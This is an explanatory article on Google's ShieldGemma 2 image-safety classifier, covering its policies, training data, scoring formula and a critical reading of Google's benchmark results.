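# ShieldGemma 2: Google's open image-safety classifier

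## What ShieldGemma 2 is, what it looks for and where it is used

ShieldGemma 2 is a safety classifier for images, a model that judges whether an image breaks a rule. Developers use safety classifiers to filter what enters or leaves another AI system. Google released ShieldGemma 2 on 12 March 2025 with 4 billion parameters and open weights, so anyone who accepts the licence can download, run and fine-tune it. It is based on Gemma 3, a family of small open models. Most of these are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

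ShieldGemma 2 receives one image and one written policy, and returns a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the image violates the policy. Google supplies three default policies, which cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. The model scores images but does not block them. The developer chooses a threshold, and the application treats any image that scores above it as violating.

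### Where the filter sits

*Safer and Multimodal*, Google's announcement of the model (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025), recommends using ShieldGemma 2 as an input filter for a vision-language model or as an output filter for an image generator.

Suppose someone uploads a holiday photograph to a chat assistant and asks where it was taken. Before passing the photograph to the assistant's vision-language model, the application runs it through ShieldGemma 2 three times, once with each default policy. If the scores are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.04 and the threshold is 0.5, the application passes the photograph on and the assistant answers. A photograph of a mutilated body might score 0.9 on the violence policy, so the application would withhold it from the model and have to give the user some other reply. Google says in the safeguards guide of its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit that most popular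 chatbots fall back on a canned refusal.

When an application uses ShieldGemma 2 with an image generator, it holds back each generated picture until the classifier has scored it. The classifier receives the picture without the user's prompt, which suits this use well because a gory picture scores high whether or not the user asked for gore.

The same narrowness is a weakness when the model screens input images. A photograph of a medicine cabinet breaks no policy, and its score stays the same even if the user's question asks for a lethal dose. Zeng, Kurniawan, Mullins and colleagues (2025) state in their technical report, *ShieldGemma 2*, that the model handles single images and that they did not design it for conversations that mix images and text. An assistant that accepts both therefore also needs a text filter.

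### Counting a filter's mistakes

Any such filter will flag some acceptable images and miss some violating ones. In an invented example that illustrates the usual measures of these errors, an application scores ten images against the violence policy, and four of them actually violate it.

| Image | Breaks the policy? | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 |
| B | yes | 0.80 |
| C | yes | 0.60 |
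| D | yes | 0.30 |
| E | no | 0.70 |
| F | no | 0.55 |
| G | no | 0.40 |
| H | no | 0.20 |
| I | no | 0.10 |
| J | no | 0.02 |

Four of the 10 images break the policy, so the base rate, the share of violating images in the set, is 40%. With the threshold at 0.5, the application flags A, B, C, E and F. Three of those five images break the policy, so precision, the share of flagged images that are violations, is 60%. The filter flags three of the four violating images, so recall, the share of violations it flags, is 75%. It also wrongly flags two of the six acceptable images, which makes the false positive rate 33%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

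If the developer raises the threshold to 0.75, the application flags only A and B. Precision rises to 100%, the false positive rate falls to zero, and recall drops to 50%. F1 is again 0.67, so the developer cannot tell from F1 alone whether it describes the first filter, which annoys users with false alarms, or the second, which lets half the violent images through.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, so it can change even when the classifier doesn't. If the first filter, with its recall of 75% and false positive rate of 33%, checks 2,000 images of which only 20 break the policy, it catches 15 of the 20 but also flags 660 of the 1,980 acceptable images. About 2% of its flags are then right, down from 60%.

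### From text to images

The first ShieldGemma models accepted only text. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) announced them on 31 July 2024 in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google built all three on Gemma 2. It intended the smallest for live filtering, where any delay affects the user, and the larger two for offline work. The models targeted four harms: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Their technical report, *ShieldGemma* (2024), also defines violence and obscenity. Google trained the models on all six types but reported results only for the four targets.

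Google released ShieldGemma 2 on the same day as Gemma 3, and Farabet and Warkentin (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3*, presented it as a ready-made safety checker for image applications. Unlike its predecessors, which took text, it takes images. It comes only in a 4B size, probably because that is the smallest Gemma 3 model that can read images and a filter that runs on every picture has to use little compute.

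ShieldGemma 2 does not replace the earlier text models, despite the "2" in its name, because it cannot do their job of classifying text. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* product page adds to the confusion by opening with a description of the Gemma 2 text classifiers.

### The three default policies

The sexual policy forbids images of "explicit or graphic sexual acts". Its examples are pornography, erotic nudity, and depictions of rape or sexual assault. The dangerous-content policy forbids an image that "facilitates or encourages activities that could cause real-world harm", such as building firearms or explosives, promoting terrorism, or giving instructions for suicide. The violence policy forbids "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", such as extreme injury, the moment of death, gratuitous violence against animals, or excessive blood and gore.

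The model receives each policy inside a fixed prompt that instructs it to follow the policy's specific language and add no interpretation of its own. The policy's exact wording therefore determines what should count as a violation, though the model's score for a particular image can still depart from that wording.

Read plainly, the default policy allows non-sexual nudity. The only nudity it names is erotic, and an image of a life-drawing model, a marble statue or a mother breastfeeding shows no sexual act. Images that people may disagree about calling erotic, such as lingerie advertisements, are harder to judge. A children's service might want to block all nudity, and the default policy is unsuitable for that. LlavaGuard, a rival open classifier, has separate categories for sexual content and nudity.

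If a news photograph of a war victim shows extreme injury, it matches one of the policy's listed examples, and the policy makes no exception for journalism. The violence definition for the text-only generation, given in *ShieldGemma*, exempted material with historical, educational, medical or scientific context. The image policy dropped these exceptions, perhaps because a picture without its caption seldom shows why someone published it. The word "gratuitous" leaves a little room for argument, but a newsroom that relied on the default policy would have to expect blocked photographs. A picture of a covered body, or of mourners, should pass.

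The wording of the dangerous-content policy allows an image of a rifle in a shop window, because the image doesn't teach anyone to build a weapon and encourages violence only on a strained reading. The model may not follow that wording closely. To illustrate how they generated training images for this policy, Zeng and colleagues give a prompt for a painting of a man firing an AK-47 into a crowded Marrakech market. Such a painting depicts an attack without obviously facilitating or encouraging one. If the training labels counted similar pictures as violations, the model learned a broader rule than the written one and may give higher scores to images of guns in general.

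None of ShieldGemma 2's three policies prohibits hate symbols as such, so a swastika sprayed on a wall does not violate them. The flag of a terrorist group, however, might count as promotion of terrorism.

### What no default policy covers

The image model's three default policies don't cover hate or harassment, which were two of the text models' four targets. They also don't cover stereotypes or deception. If a generator drew every nurse as a woman and every burglar as a black man, its pictures would pass all three policies, as would a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe.

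UnsafeBench, a public set of about 10,000 real and AI-generated images labeled for 11 kinds of unsafe content, gives a rough idea of how much ShieldGemma 2's policies don't cover. Zeng and colleagues tested the model only on the categories closest to those policies, which were sexual content, violence and self-harm. They left out categories including hate, harassment, deception, political content and spam.

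The model's scope also excludes harm that arises from combining an image with words written on it, according to Zeng and colleagues. For example, a harmless photograph can become a threat when someone writes a caption across it.

Developers can also write their own policy, such as one for hate symbols, and the model will return a score for it. But Google fine-tuned the model only for the three policies, so developers would have to test the scores for any other policy before trusting them.

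ShieldGemma 2 has no policy for child sexual abuse material, and Google reports no test of the model on it. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the company filtered this material out of the training data to exclude illegal content. This filtering does not make the model a detector. The sexual policy might flag some of these images, but it does not distinguish children from adults. A service that must find and report them needs a different tool.

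### Licence, distribution and software

ShieldGemma 2 belongs to Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance, tools, datasets and models for people who build AI applications. Developers can get the weights from Hugging Face and Kaggle, two public model repositories, or from Model Garden, Google Cloud's model catalogue. Replicate, which runs models for paying customers, and AIKosh, the Indian government's AI portal, also list it.

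Kurniawan and colleagues state that every tool that supports Gemma 3 also supports ShieldGemma 2, including Transformers, JAX, Keras and Ollama. However, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, ShieldGemma 2 does not support the image cropping that Gemma 3 uses. Small details in large images may therefore be harder for it to detect.

ShieldGemma 2's weights are open, and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* allow people to use, modify and redistribute the model under certain conditions. Anyone who passes it on must include the terms, bind the next user to the same restrictions and mark any modified files. Google may restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaches the terms. If the agreement is terminated, the user must delete every copy. The terms incorporate Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which bans uses including generating violent extremist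 content, facilitating spam and trying to circumvent safety filters.

### Who uses it

Few users of ShieldGemma 2 are publicly documented. At the end of May 2026, Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* on Hugging Face showed 3,346 downloads in the past month, one demonstration app and no inference provider. These modest figures are a weak guide to use because they leave out Kaggle and Google Cloud, and because a company that downloads the weights once can filter millions of images with them.

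Most of the named integrations found use the older text models, which can't read images. Guardrails AI's *Shield Gemma* validator, a ready-made check for chatbot developers, runs the 2B text model. BentoML's *LLM safety* tutorial uses a text ShieldGemma to reject prompts that score above a chosen harm threshold before they reach a more expensive model.

Researchers have also used ShieldGemma 2 to estimate how much of a training dataset is unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studies how unsafe training images affect what an image generator later produces. Its main filter was LlavaGuard, and the researchers ran three other classifiers over the same 7.94 million training images as a check. The paper lists one of them only as "ShieldGemma", which must mean ShieldGemma 2, since the first generation cannot read images. It flagged 1.72% of the images, compared with 1.21% for LlavaGuard, 2.43% for the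 safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 12.76% for Meta's Llama Guard 3.

ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard flagged nearly the same number of images in this pool, but largely different ones. About two thirds of ShieldGemma's flags, some 94,000 out of roughly 137,000, fell on images that LlavaGuard considered safe. Those 94,000 are only 1.2% of the images LlavaGuard passed, and ShieldGemma passed the other 98.8% too. Such high agreement on safe images is to be expected, because hardly any images in the pool are unsafe by either standard.

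No successor seems to have appeared. In August 2026 Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation covered only versions 1 and 2. Google Cloud's catalogue, *Use Gemma open models*, included Gemma 4 by October 2026 but still listed ShieldGemma 2 only in its 4B size, with no later version. Kurniawan and colleagues had planned smaller sizes, more harm areas and alignment with the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Neither source lists a model that fits those plans.

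Other companies now offer similar classifiers. On 4 August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier with open weights. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it checks text, images, or both together against a policy that the developer writes as a plain question. Mistral trained it on deliberately similar policies so that it could handle rules that were not in its training data. Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without Google's use restrictions.

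## How the model was trained and how it scores an image

Google made ShieldGemma 2 by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, which could already answer questions about pictures, on the single task of judging whether an image breaks a given policy. Each training example consists of an image, a policy and the correct answer. Google generated some of the images and took the rest from the web. It used another of its models, Gemini 2 Flash, to produce the answers.

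### Generated images

Zeng and colleagues used Simula, an internal Google system, to generate about 10,000 images for each of the three default policies. Davidson, Harkous and colleagues introduced Simula in *Orchestrating Synthetic Data with Reasoning* (2025). Davidson and Harkous list ShieldGemma among the models that Simula helped Google build in *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world* (2026).

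The process starts with a written definition of the problem, which contains the policy, its exceptions, the input and output formats, and a few examples. The system uses this definition to build several trees of categories. One tree holds topics, which run from broad to narrow. Others hold contexts, regions, groups of people, and image styles such as pixel art.

The system then combines leaves from the different trees into an image prompt. For the painting of a gunman in a Marrakech market, the leaves were terrorism (narrowed to arms and ammunition), social media, Africa and pointillism. The social media leaf is not visible in the finished prompt, so a prompt does not always reflect every leaf. Imagen, Google's image generator, turned the prompts into pictures of various shapes and resolutions. Zeng and colleagues repeated this for several rounds, adjusting the trees and adding examples after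 assessing each batch.

The trees are meant to make the images more varied. If someone just asks a generator for thousands of violent pictures, many will look alike. But if the trees offered, say, 20 sub-topics, 10 contexts, 8 regions and 12 styles, there would be 19,200 combinations, so 10,000 images could each use a different one and still cover only about half of them.

A category that is missing from the tree will probably be missing from the images too. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, describe Simula's method for preventing such gaps. A model proposes sub-categories several times, and a second call to the model then adds, merges or removes entries. On conceptual subjects, such as types of harm, the resulting trees covered 78% of the categories in experts' trees, compared with 50% for trees the model wrote without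 these steps. The comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model than the one that labelled ShieldGemma 2's data, so the figures are only a rough guide to the trees used for ShieldGemma 2.

### Photographs from the web

The natural images came from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion images with captions. Violating images are presumably rare in it, so a random sample would have contained mostly harmless images. Zeng and colleagues drew a large random sample and ran a text safety classifier over the captions. They kept images whose captions had a probability above 0.1 of violating at least one category, according to the classifier, and then randomly chose 120,000 of these.

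The low cut-off of 0.1 admits many images that break no policy. For example, a photograph of a courthouse might pass because its caption describes a murder trial. The model needs such images to learn to distinguish violations from acceptable images. But the filter used only the caption, so it would have excluded a gory photograph captioned "Saturday afternoon", along with most everyday photographs with similarly ordinary captions. The web images in the training set are therefore quite unlike the holiday pictures and receipts that people upload to a chat assistant.

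### Borderline cases

Zeng and colleagues also made training images that they call borderline adversarial data. They generated image prompts that the first ShieldGemma misclassified, as measured against a much larger judge based on Gemini, and then created images from those prompts. The first ShieldGemma accepts only text, so it must have classified the wording of the prompts.

The researchers looked for both false positives and false negatives. In two invented examples, the small classifier might flag a prompt about a butcher hosing blood off a tiled floor that the judge labels acceptable, or miss a prompt about a man lying very still at the foot of a cliff that the judge labels a moment of death. The researchers wanted the 4-billion-parameter model to match Gemini more closely on borderline cases. A version trained without this data did somewhat worse on two of the three policies.

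This method treats the larger judge as correct whenever the two models disagree, though the judge is also most likely to be wrong in borderline cases. It also selects prompts that are confusing as text, but the resulting images may not be confusing. For example, a prompt full of euphemisms can produce an unmistakably pornographic image.

### Labels from Gemini

For the first ShieldGemma, three people rated each example and the majority decided the label, according to *ShieldGemma*. Partly to limit that work, Google cut the training set to 10,500 examples. For ShieldGemma 2, it automated the labelling, which let it use more than ten times that number of images.

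Zeng and colleagues gave Gemini 2 Flash detailed safety policies and a few labelled examples. They also had it use Tree-of-Thoughts, a technique that breaks a decision into smaller questions, with each question depending on the previous answer. They did not publish the questions, but for the violence policy, Gemini might first decide whether the image shows an injury. If it does, Gemini might then decide whether the injury is extreme; if not, whether the image shows another kind of violence. If Google changes a policy, it can rewrite the labelling prompt and run Gemini again without training new raters.

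The drawback is that ShieldGemma 2 learned Gemini's interpretation of the policies from its labels. Random labelling errors would largely cancel out over so many images, but consistent ones, such as those from reading the dangerous-content policy too broadly, would not. The prompt's instruction to follow the exact wording can't prevent this, because the model learned how to apply that wording from the labels. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often Gemini's labels were correct.

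Davidson, Seguin and colleagues found some evidence of how much the teacher's quality matters, though they tested only text. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to teach Gemma 3 4B, the small model that ShieldGemma 2 is built on. The teacher scored 88% on school mathematics, and training on the hardest examples gave the student 10% higher accuracy than training on the easiest. The teacher scored only 57% on law exams, and there the student improved with more data only when the examples were easy. The borderline images are the hard examples in ShieldGemma 2's training, so they may have helped little, or even done some harm, where Gemini 2 Flash judged them poorly.

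Google states in its model card that people also labelled images and looked for cases the model had missed. This statement is in the card's evaluation section, so it probably refers to people who checked test images between rounds of development. That would fit the technical report, in which Zeng and colleagues write that automated labels removed the need for extensive human annotation. Neither document gives the number of people or images involved, or how often a person overruled Gemini.

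### Fine-tuning

Zeng and colleagues randomly split the training data into two equal parts. They trained the model to answer only Yes or No on one part, and to give a label and a short reason on the other. A separate language model had condensed each short reason from the longer reasoning behind the label. The reasons were meant to improve the model's reasoning about safety, but Zeng and colleagues did not report results for a version trained without them, so it's unclear whether the reasons helped.

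Training ran for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 64, or 256,000 examples. The generated and web images total about 150,000, not counting the borderline set, whose size Zeng and colleagues do not give. If they paired each image with a single policy, the model processed each image less than twice on average. If they paired each image with all three, training ended before the model had processed every pair.

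### From an image to a score

Like other language models, ShieldGemma 2 assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An application can use the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" without having the model write anything, which Google calls scoring mode. In *ShieldGemma*, Google strongly advised against chatting with the earlier text models because they had no safety training for conversation.

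The input begins with the image. The text that follows casts the model as a policy expert, tells it to keep to the policy's wording, and gives the policy between two markers. It ends with the question "Does the image violate the above policy?" and an instruction to start the answer with Yes or No. The violation score is then

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + a) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2a)

LL is the log likelihood of a token, the logarithm of its probability. T is a temperature. When T is 1, the two exponential terms are the probabilities of Yes and No, because the exponential undoes the logarithm. Values of T above 1 pull the score towards 0.5. The constant a also pulls it towards 0.5, most strongly when the model assigns low probability to both words.

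Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.2 and No a probability of 0.7, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other tokens. With T = 1 and a = 0, the score is 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22. With T = 1 and a = 0.1, it is 0.3 / 1.1, or 0.27. With T = 2 and a = 0, the formula uses the square roots of the probabilities, and the score is 0.447 / (0.447 + 0.837), or 0.35.

| Settings | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
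|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, a = 0 | 0.22 | passes | passes |
| T = 1, a = 0.1 | 0.27 | passes | passes |
| T = 2, a = 0 | 0.35 | flagged | passes |

The settings can change the outcome at any threshold except 0.5, because the score exceeds 0.5 only if Yes is more probable than No, whatever the settings. A threshold of 0.3 at T = 2 is as strict as one of about 0.16 at T = 1, so developers who copy someone else's threshold need to copy the settings too.

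Changing T while a is 0 never changes which of two images scores higher, and a developer could get the same effect by moving the threshold. A positive value of a can change the order. Suppose the probabilities of Yes and No are 0.02 and 0.01 for one image, and 0.6 and 0.4 for another. The first image scores higher with a = 0 (0.67 against 0.60) and lower with a = 0.1 (0.52 against 0.58). This should rarely matter, since the fine-tuned model ought to put nearly all its probability on Yes and No.

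Google tested the first ShieldGemma with T = 1 and a = 0, but Zeng and colleagues do not state the values for ShieldGemma 2. Hugging Face (2025) uses T = 1 and a = 0 in its code for the model. The code returns the probability of Yes first and of No second, but in a code comment, Hugging Face recommends using the second number to detect violations. A filter that did so would block safe images and let violating ones through.

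### One request for each policy

The prompt is designed to hold one policy and one question. If a developer put all three policies into it, a Yes would not show which policy the image broke, and the application could not apply a different threshold to each. Hugging Face's code therefore builds a separate prompt for each pair of image and policy, so four images and three policies produce 12 prompts.

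Three requests about the same image need not take three times as much computation as one. The model's internal results for the image don't depend on the text that comes after it, and the image and opening instructions are the same for every policy. An application can therefore process this part once, store the results and process only the policy and final question for each request. Zeng and colleagues recommend this technique, called context caching. It should save a good deal of computation, because an image takes up 256 tokens while a default policy is only about 30 words long. Hugging Face's code doesn't do this automatically. It puts a new copy of the image into each prompt.

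### Policies that users write

Kurniawan and colleagues invite developers to edit the prompt template, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to add a policy by giving it a name and a description. If the name matches that of a default policy, the new description replaces the default one.

Google warns that the model is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes a policy, and that it may behave unpredictably when the wording is ambiguous or nuanced. Google's own prompts differ slightly, forbidding "Sexually Explicit Information" in the technical report and "Sexually Explicit content" in the model card, though this difference is probably harmless.

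The training may explain part of the problem. Fine-tuning used only the three default policies, so a model can get the right answers by recognising which policy is in the prompt, without taking account of every clause. If a developer then adds "medical images are allowed" to the violence policy, the scores for surgical photographs might hardly change. Mistral trained Shieldstral on deliberately similar policies, which should make this shortcut less useful.

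A developer who wants to ban hate symbols should therefore collect images that break the new rule and images that nearly do, such as a swastika on a Hindu temple, and use the model's scores on them to choose a threshold. Scoring the same images with a second wording of the policy would also be worthwhile. If many decisions change, the developer could fine-tune the model on the new rule, perhaps with labels from a larger model, as Google did.

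### Other limits of the design

Zeng and colleagues exclude harm that arises only from combining a picture with the words on it. This affects the model's default policy on dangerous content, which covers instructions for suicide, because pictures often need words to give instructions. The model may still be able to read text in an image, so a picture of a page of written instructions might score high, since those words are harmful on their own.

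Conversations that mix text and images are also out of scope. Hugging Face's code accepts no user text and reports an error if a request contains two images. If someone spreads the steps for building a bomb over six drawings, the model scores each drawing separately, and some may show only a pipe or a clock.

Google says the training data was only in English. The trees of regions varied the settings of the generated images, but they did not train the model to apply a policy written in Hindi or to judge a poster with Arabic text. Google also cautions that few benchmarks exist for content moderation, and that its training and test data may not represent real use.

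## Google's own tests

Google has published results from two tests of ShieldGemma 2, one on an internal benchmark it built from generated images and the other on part of UnsafeBench, which it relabelled according to its own policies. ShieldGemma 2 did best on most measures, though its lead depends a good deal on how Google set up the tests.

### The internal benchmark

The internal benchmark has about 500 images for each policy. The base rate is 39% for sexual content, 67% for dangerous content and 32% for violence. Google compared ShieldGemma 2 with Gemma 3 4B (the model it was fine-tuned from), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard 7B. These were reasonable comparisons in early 2025, but much stronger models have appeared since. The table shows F1 scores from the technical report, *ShieldGemma 2*, with precision and recall in brackets, all in percent.

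| Model | Sexual content | Dangerous content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6 (87.6 / 89.7) | 93.7 (95.6 / 91.9) | 85.0 (80.3 / 90.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5 (77.7 / 87.9) | 84.2 (75.9 / 94.5) | 80.1 (78.2 / 82.2) |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3 (68.3 / 97.7) | 91.0 (84.4 / 99.0) | 57.3 (40.2 / 100.0) |
| LlavaGuard 7B, Google's prompt | 80.0 (67.2 / 98.9) | 85.8 (82.3 / 89.6) | 57.0 (39.8 / 100.0) |
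| LlavaGuard 7B, its own prompt | 63.0 (47.6 / 93.1) | 80.3 (67.0 / 100.0) | 53.8 (36.8 / 100.0) |

Zeng and colleagues also report an average "PR-AUC" of 89.1% for ShieldGemma 2. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. But 89.1 equals the mean of the model's three F1 scores, so the figure is probably mislabeled.

In the violence test, about 160 of the 500 images break the policy, and ShieldGemma 2 caught about 145 of them. It also flagged about 35 of the 340 acceptable images, a false positive rate of roughly 10%. Google did not publish false positive rates, but the same arithmetic gives approximate ones for the other results.

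| Model | Sexual content | Dangerous content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 61% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| LlavaGuard 7B, Google's prompt | 31% | 39% | 71% |

Fine-tuning helped in different ways on different policies. On dangerous content, Gemma 3 wrongly flagged about 100 of the 165 acceptable images, while ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged only about 14. However, ShieldGemma 2 missed about nine more violating images than Gemma 3. On violence, the two models raised nearly the same number of false alarms, and ShieldGemma 2 caught about 13 more violating images.

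ShieldGemma 2's false positive rates are almost equal across the policies, so its high F1 on dangerous content is due in large part to the high share of the test images that were violations. If only 32% of the dangerous-content images had been violations, as in the violence set, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 87 instead of 93.7.

A model can get a high F1 on that set without looking at the images. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything. That strategy scores 2b / (1 + b), where b is the base rate, which is about 80 on dangerous content and 48 on violence. ShieldGemma 2 beats it by 13 points on dangerous content and by 37 on violence, so its violence result is arguably more impressive despite the lower score.

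### When violations are rare

A live service will usually receive far fewer violations than one image in three. Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 1% of them, or 100, break the violence policy. At the benchmark's error rates, ShieldGemma 2 catches about 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags over 1,000 of the 9,900 acceptable images. Its precision is then about 8%, down from 80%. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

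precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Other kinds of filter have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, one detector had a precision of 57% and an ensemble of detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The F1 scores also understate how much ShieldGemma 2's advantage over GPT-4o mini matters on a live service, because GPT-4o mini would wrongly flag about 6,900 of the 9,900 acceptable images.

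The calculation assumes that the service would have the same error rates as the benchmark, which may not be true. Google generated the benchmark images to test its policies, so even the acceptable ones are probably closer to violence than a photograph of a dog or a receipt. If the false positive rate on everyday uploads were 1%, there would be about 99 false alarms and precision would be 48%. Recall could also be higher or lower than on the benchmark. Even for images like those in the benchmark, 340 acceptable images are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. It could plausibly be from 8% to 14%, which would put precision at about 6% to 11%.

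Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text filter on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. For English messages that try to manipulate people into giving up information or access, its precision was 95.7%. If only 1% of messages were harmful, its precision could be as low as 8.3%, allowing for sampling error. He therefore advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic.

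### How fair the comparison was

Google made the benchmark with an internal pipeline much like the one that produced the synthetic training images. ShieldGemma 2 had therefore trained on thousands of images with similar subjects and styles, and the other models presumably had not. Zeng and colleagues do not state whether they reserved any branches of the trees for testing.

It's hard to tell how much this helped. Tuzhykov found that the text filter caught 93.6% of harmful messages written by Claude, 89.5% of those by Gemini and 67.9% of those by Qwen models. He used Qwen only for a small control set, so its figure comes from just 28 messages, and he did not know what data the filter was trained on. Still, results can vary a lot with the generator, and Google could have checked this by adding pictures from an image generator other than its own.

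Google also applied optimal thresholds to ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3, but not to GPT-4o mini or LlavaGuard. It published neither the thresholds nor the data it used to choose them. If it chose the thresholds using the test images, the scores for those two models are slightly too high.

When Zeng and colleagues used ShieldGemma 2's plain Yes or No answer instead of the thresholds that maximize F1, F1 fell by only 0.8%. A result from Lipton and colleagues probably explains why. If a model's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the images it scores at 0.7 are violations, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. That would put ShieldGemma 2's thresholds between about 0.43 and 0.47, close to the 0.5 at which its answer changes from No to Yes.

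GPT-4o mini might have gained more from tuning its threshold. It caught nearly every violation but raised many false alarms, which a higher threshold can reduce if the model's probabilities separate violating images from harmless ones well. Even without tuning, it was only 2.7 points behind ShieldGemma 2 on dangerous content.

Google's figures for LlavaGuard on dangerous content are inconsistent. The model card lists a precision of 67.8%, a recall of 47.2% and an F1 of 55.7, but the technical report lists an F1 of 80.3 with LlavaGuard's own prompt. The card's other two LlavaGuard results exactly match the report's results for that prompt, so the card probably shows the same setup. Google does not explain the difference, and its card on Hugging Face also has the lower figure.

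The gap of almost 25 points makes little practical difference, because LlavaGuard was no better than chance by either set of figures. It flagged about 47% of the violating images and 46% of the acceptable ones according to the card's figures, and every image according to the technical report's. LlavaGuard did much better with Google's prompt, reaching 85.8, but the card omits that run, so a reader who sees only the card will think ShieldGemma 2's lead is larger than it is.

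### The test without borderline images

Zeng and colleagues also trained a version of ShieldGemma 2 without the borderline adversarial images. Its F1 was 2.4 points lower on dangerous content (91.3 against 93.7) and 2.7 points lower on violence (82.3 against 85.0). Both versions scored 88.6 on sexual content.

The borderline images helped mainly by reducing the number of acceptable images that the model wrongly flagged. These false alarms fell from about 27 to 14 on dangerous content and from about 45 to 35 on violence. On sexual content, the model raised about four fewer false alarms but missed about three more violations, so F1 did not change.

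This is weak evidence for the method, since each difference amounts to about a dozen images and Zeng and colleagues report only one version of each model. They don't say whether they replaced the borderline images with ordinary ones, so some of the loss may come from having less training data. They also don't say who labelled the benchmark. If Gemini, which judged the borderline cases, also labelled the test images, part of the gain is closer agreement with Gemini.

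### UnsafeBench with new labels

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *UnsafeBench* by searching a web image collection and a gallery of AI-generated pictures for unsafe keywords, then labelling the results themselves. Google took the images on sexual content, violence and self-harm from the test portion, which is about a fifth of the full set, and relabelled them under its own policies on sexual content, violence and dangerous content. This left 603 images, about half of them presumably from the real world.

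One caption in the technical report gives illegal activity as the original category of the relabelled dangerous-content images, but the text gives self-harm. The total supports the text, because a fifth of the images in the three categories named there is about 602.

Google reports F1 for sexual content. For the other two policies, it reports 1 minus the false positive rate, the share of acceptable images that a model passes. All figures are percentages.

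| Model | Sexual content (F1) | Dangerous content (1 − false positive rate) | Violence (1 − false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 64.2 | 88.7 | 95.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4 | 93.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.1 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| LlavaGuard 7B, Google's prompt | 42.1 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| LlavaGuard 7B, its own prompt | 37.8 | 27.3 | 13.0 |

Google changed the measure because relabelling left very few violations of the dangerous-content and violence policies. Qu and colleagues had labelled only 185 of the 994 self-harm images as unsafe, so a fifth of the category would contain about 37 unsafe images. Their description of self-harm also includes nail-biting, hair-pulling and alcohol abuse. Google's policy forbids only images that facilitate or encourage harm, such as instructions for suicide, so it allows a picture of someone biting their nails. Qu and colleagues' violence category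 also includes combat scenes, many of which are neither shocking nor gratuitous.

On dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 raised more false alarms than Gemma 3 or GPT-4o mini. Zeng and colleagues point out that it had 100% recall, while the other two had only 80%. They do not give the number of violating images, but a recall of exactly 80% requires at least five. If there were five, ShieldGemma 2 caught all of them and the other two each missed one. A classifier that catches only 70% of such images in the long run would still catch all five about one time in six.

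For violence, ShieldGemma 2 correctly passed 95.9% of the acceptable images, far more than any other model. Google does not report its recall, the share of violating images it flagged, which matters because a filter that never flagged anything would pass 100% of the acceptable images.

ShieldGemma 2's F1 on sexual content is 24 points lower on the web images than on the internal benchmark. The web images may be harder to classify, but a smaller share of violations could also explain the drop. If 8% of the images were violations, the model would score about 64 with the same recall and false positive rate as on the internal benchmark. Google did not publish the actual share of violations. *KidsNanny* (2026) reports a higher F1 of 76.68 for ShieldGemma 2 on all 1,054 images in the sexual category.

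The two tests also show that error rates from one set of images can't safely be applied to another. Gemma 3's false positive rate on dangerous content was about 61% on the internal benchmark and 6% on UnsafeBench. For violence, the rate was higher on UnsafeBench, at 43% compared with 11% on the internal benchmark.

### Whether Google should have relabelled the images

There is a good case for relabelling UnsafeBench. ShieldGemma 2 is prompted to follow the policy's wording, and the original labels would penalise it for doing so. For example, UnsafeBench counts suggestive poses and sensual dancing as sexual content, while Google's policy forbids only explicit or graphic material. The original labels are also not especially reliable. Agreement among the annotators was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

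One objection to these tests is that Google both developed the model and produced the labels used to score it. Google does not state who relabelled the images, how often they agreed, or whether they could see ShieldGemma 2's answers. Zeng and colleagues write that the relabelling followed Google's "internal policies". If these are more detailed than the short policies in the prompt, the comparison favoured ShieldGemma 2, because it was trained on labels that Gemini assigned using detailed policies, while the other models had only the short ones.

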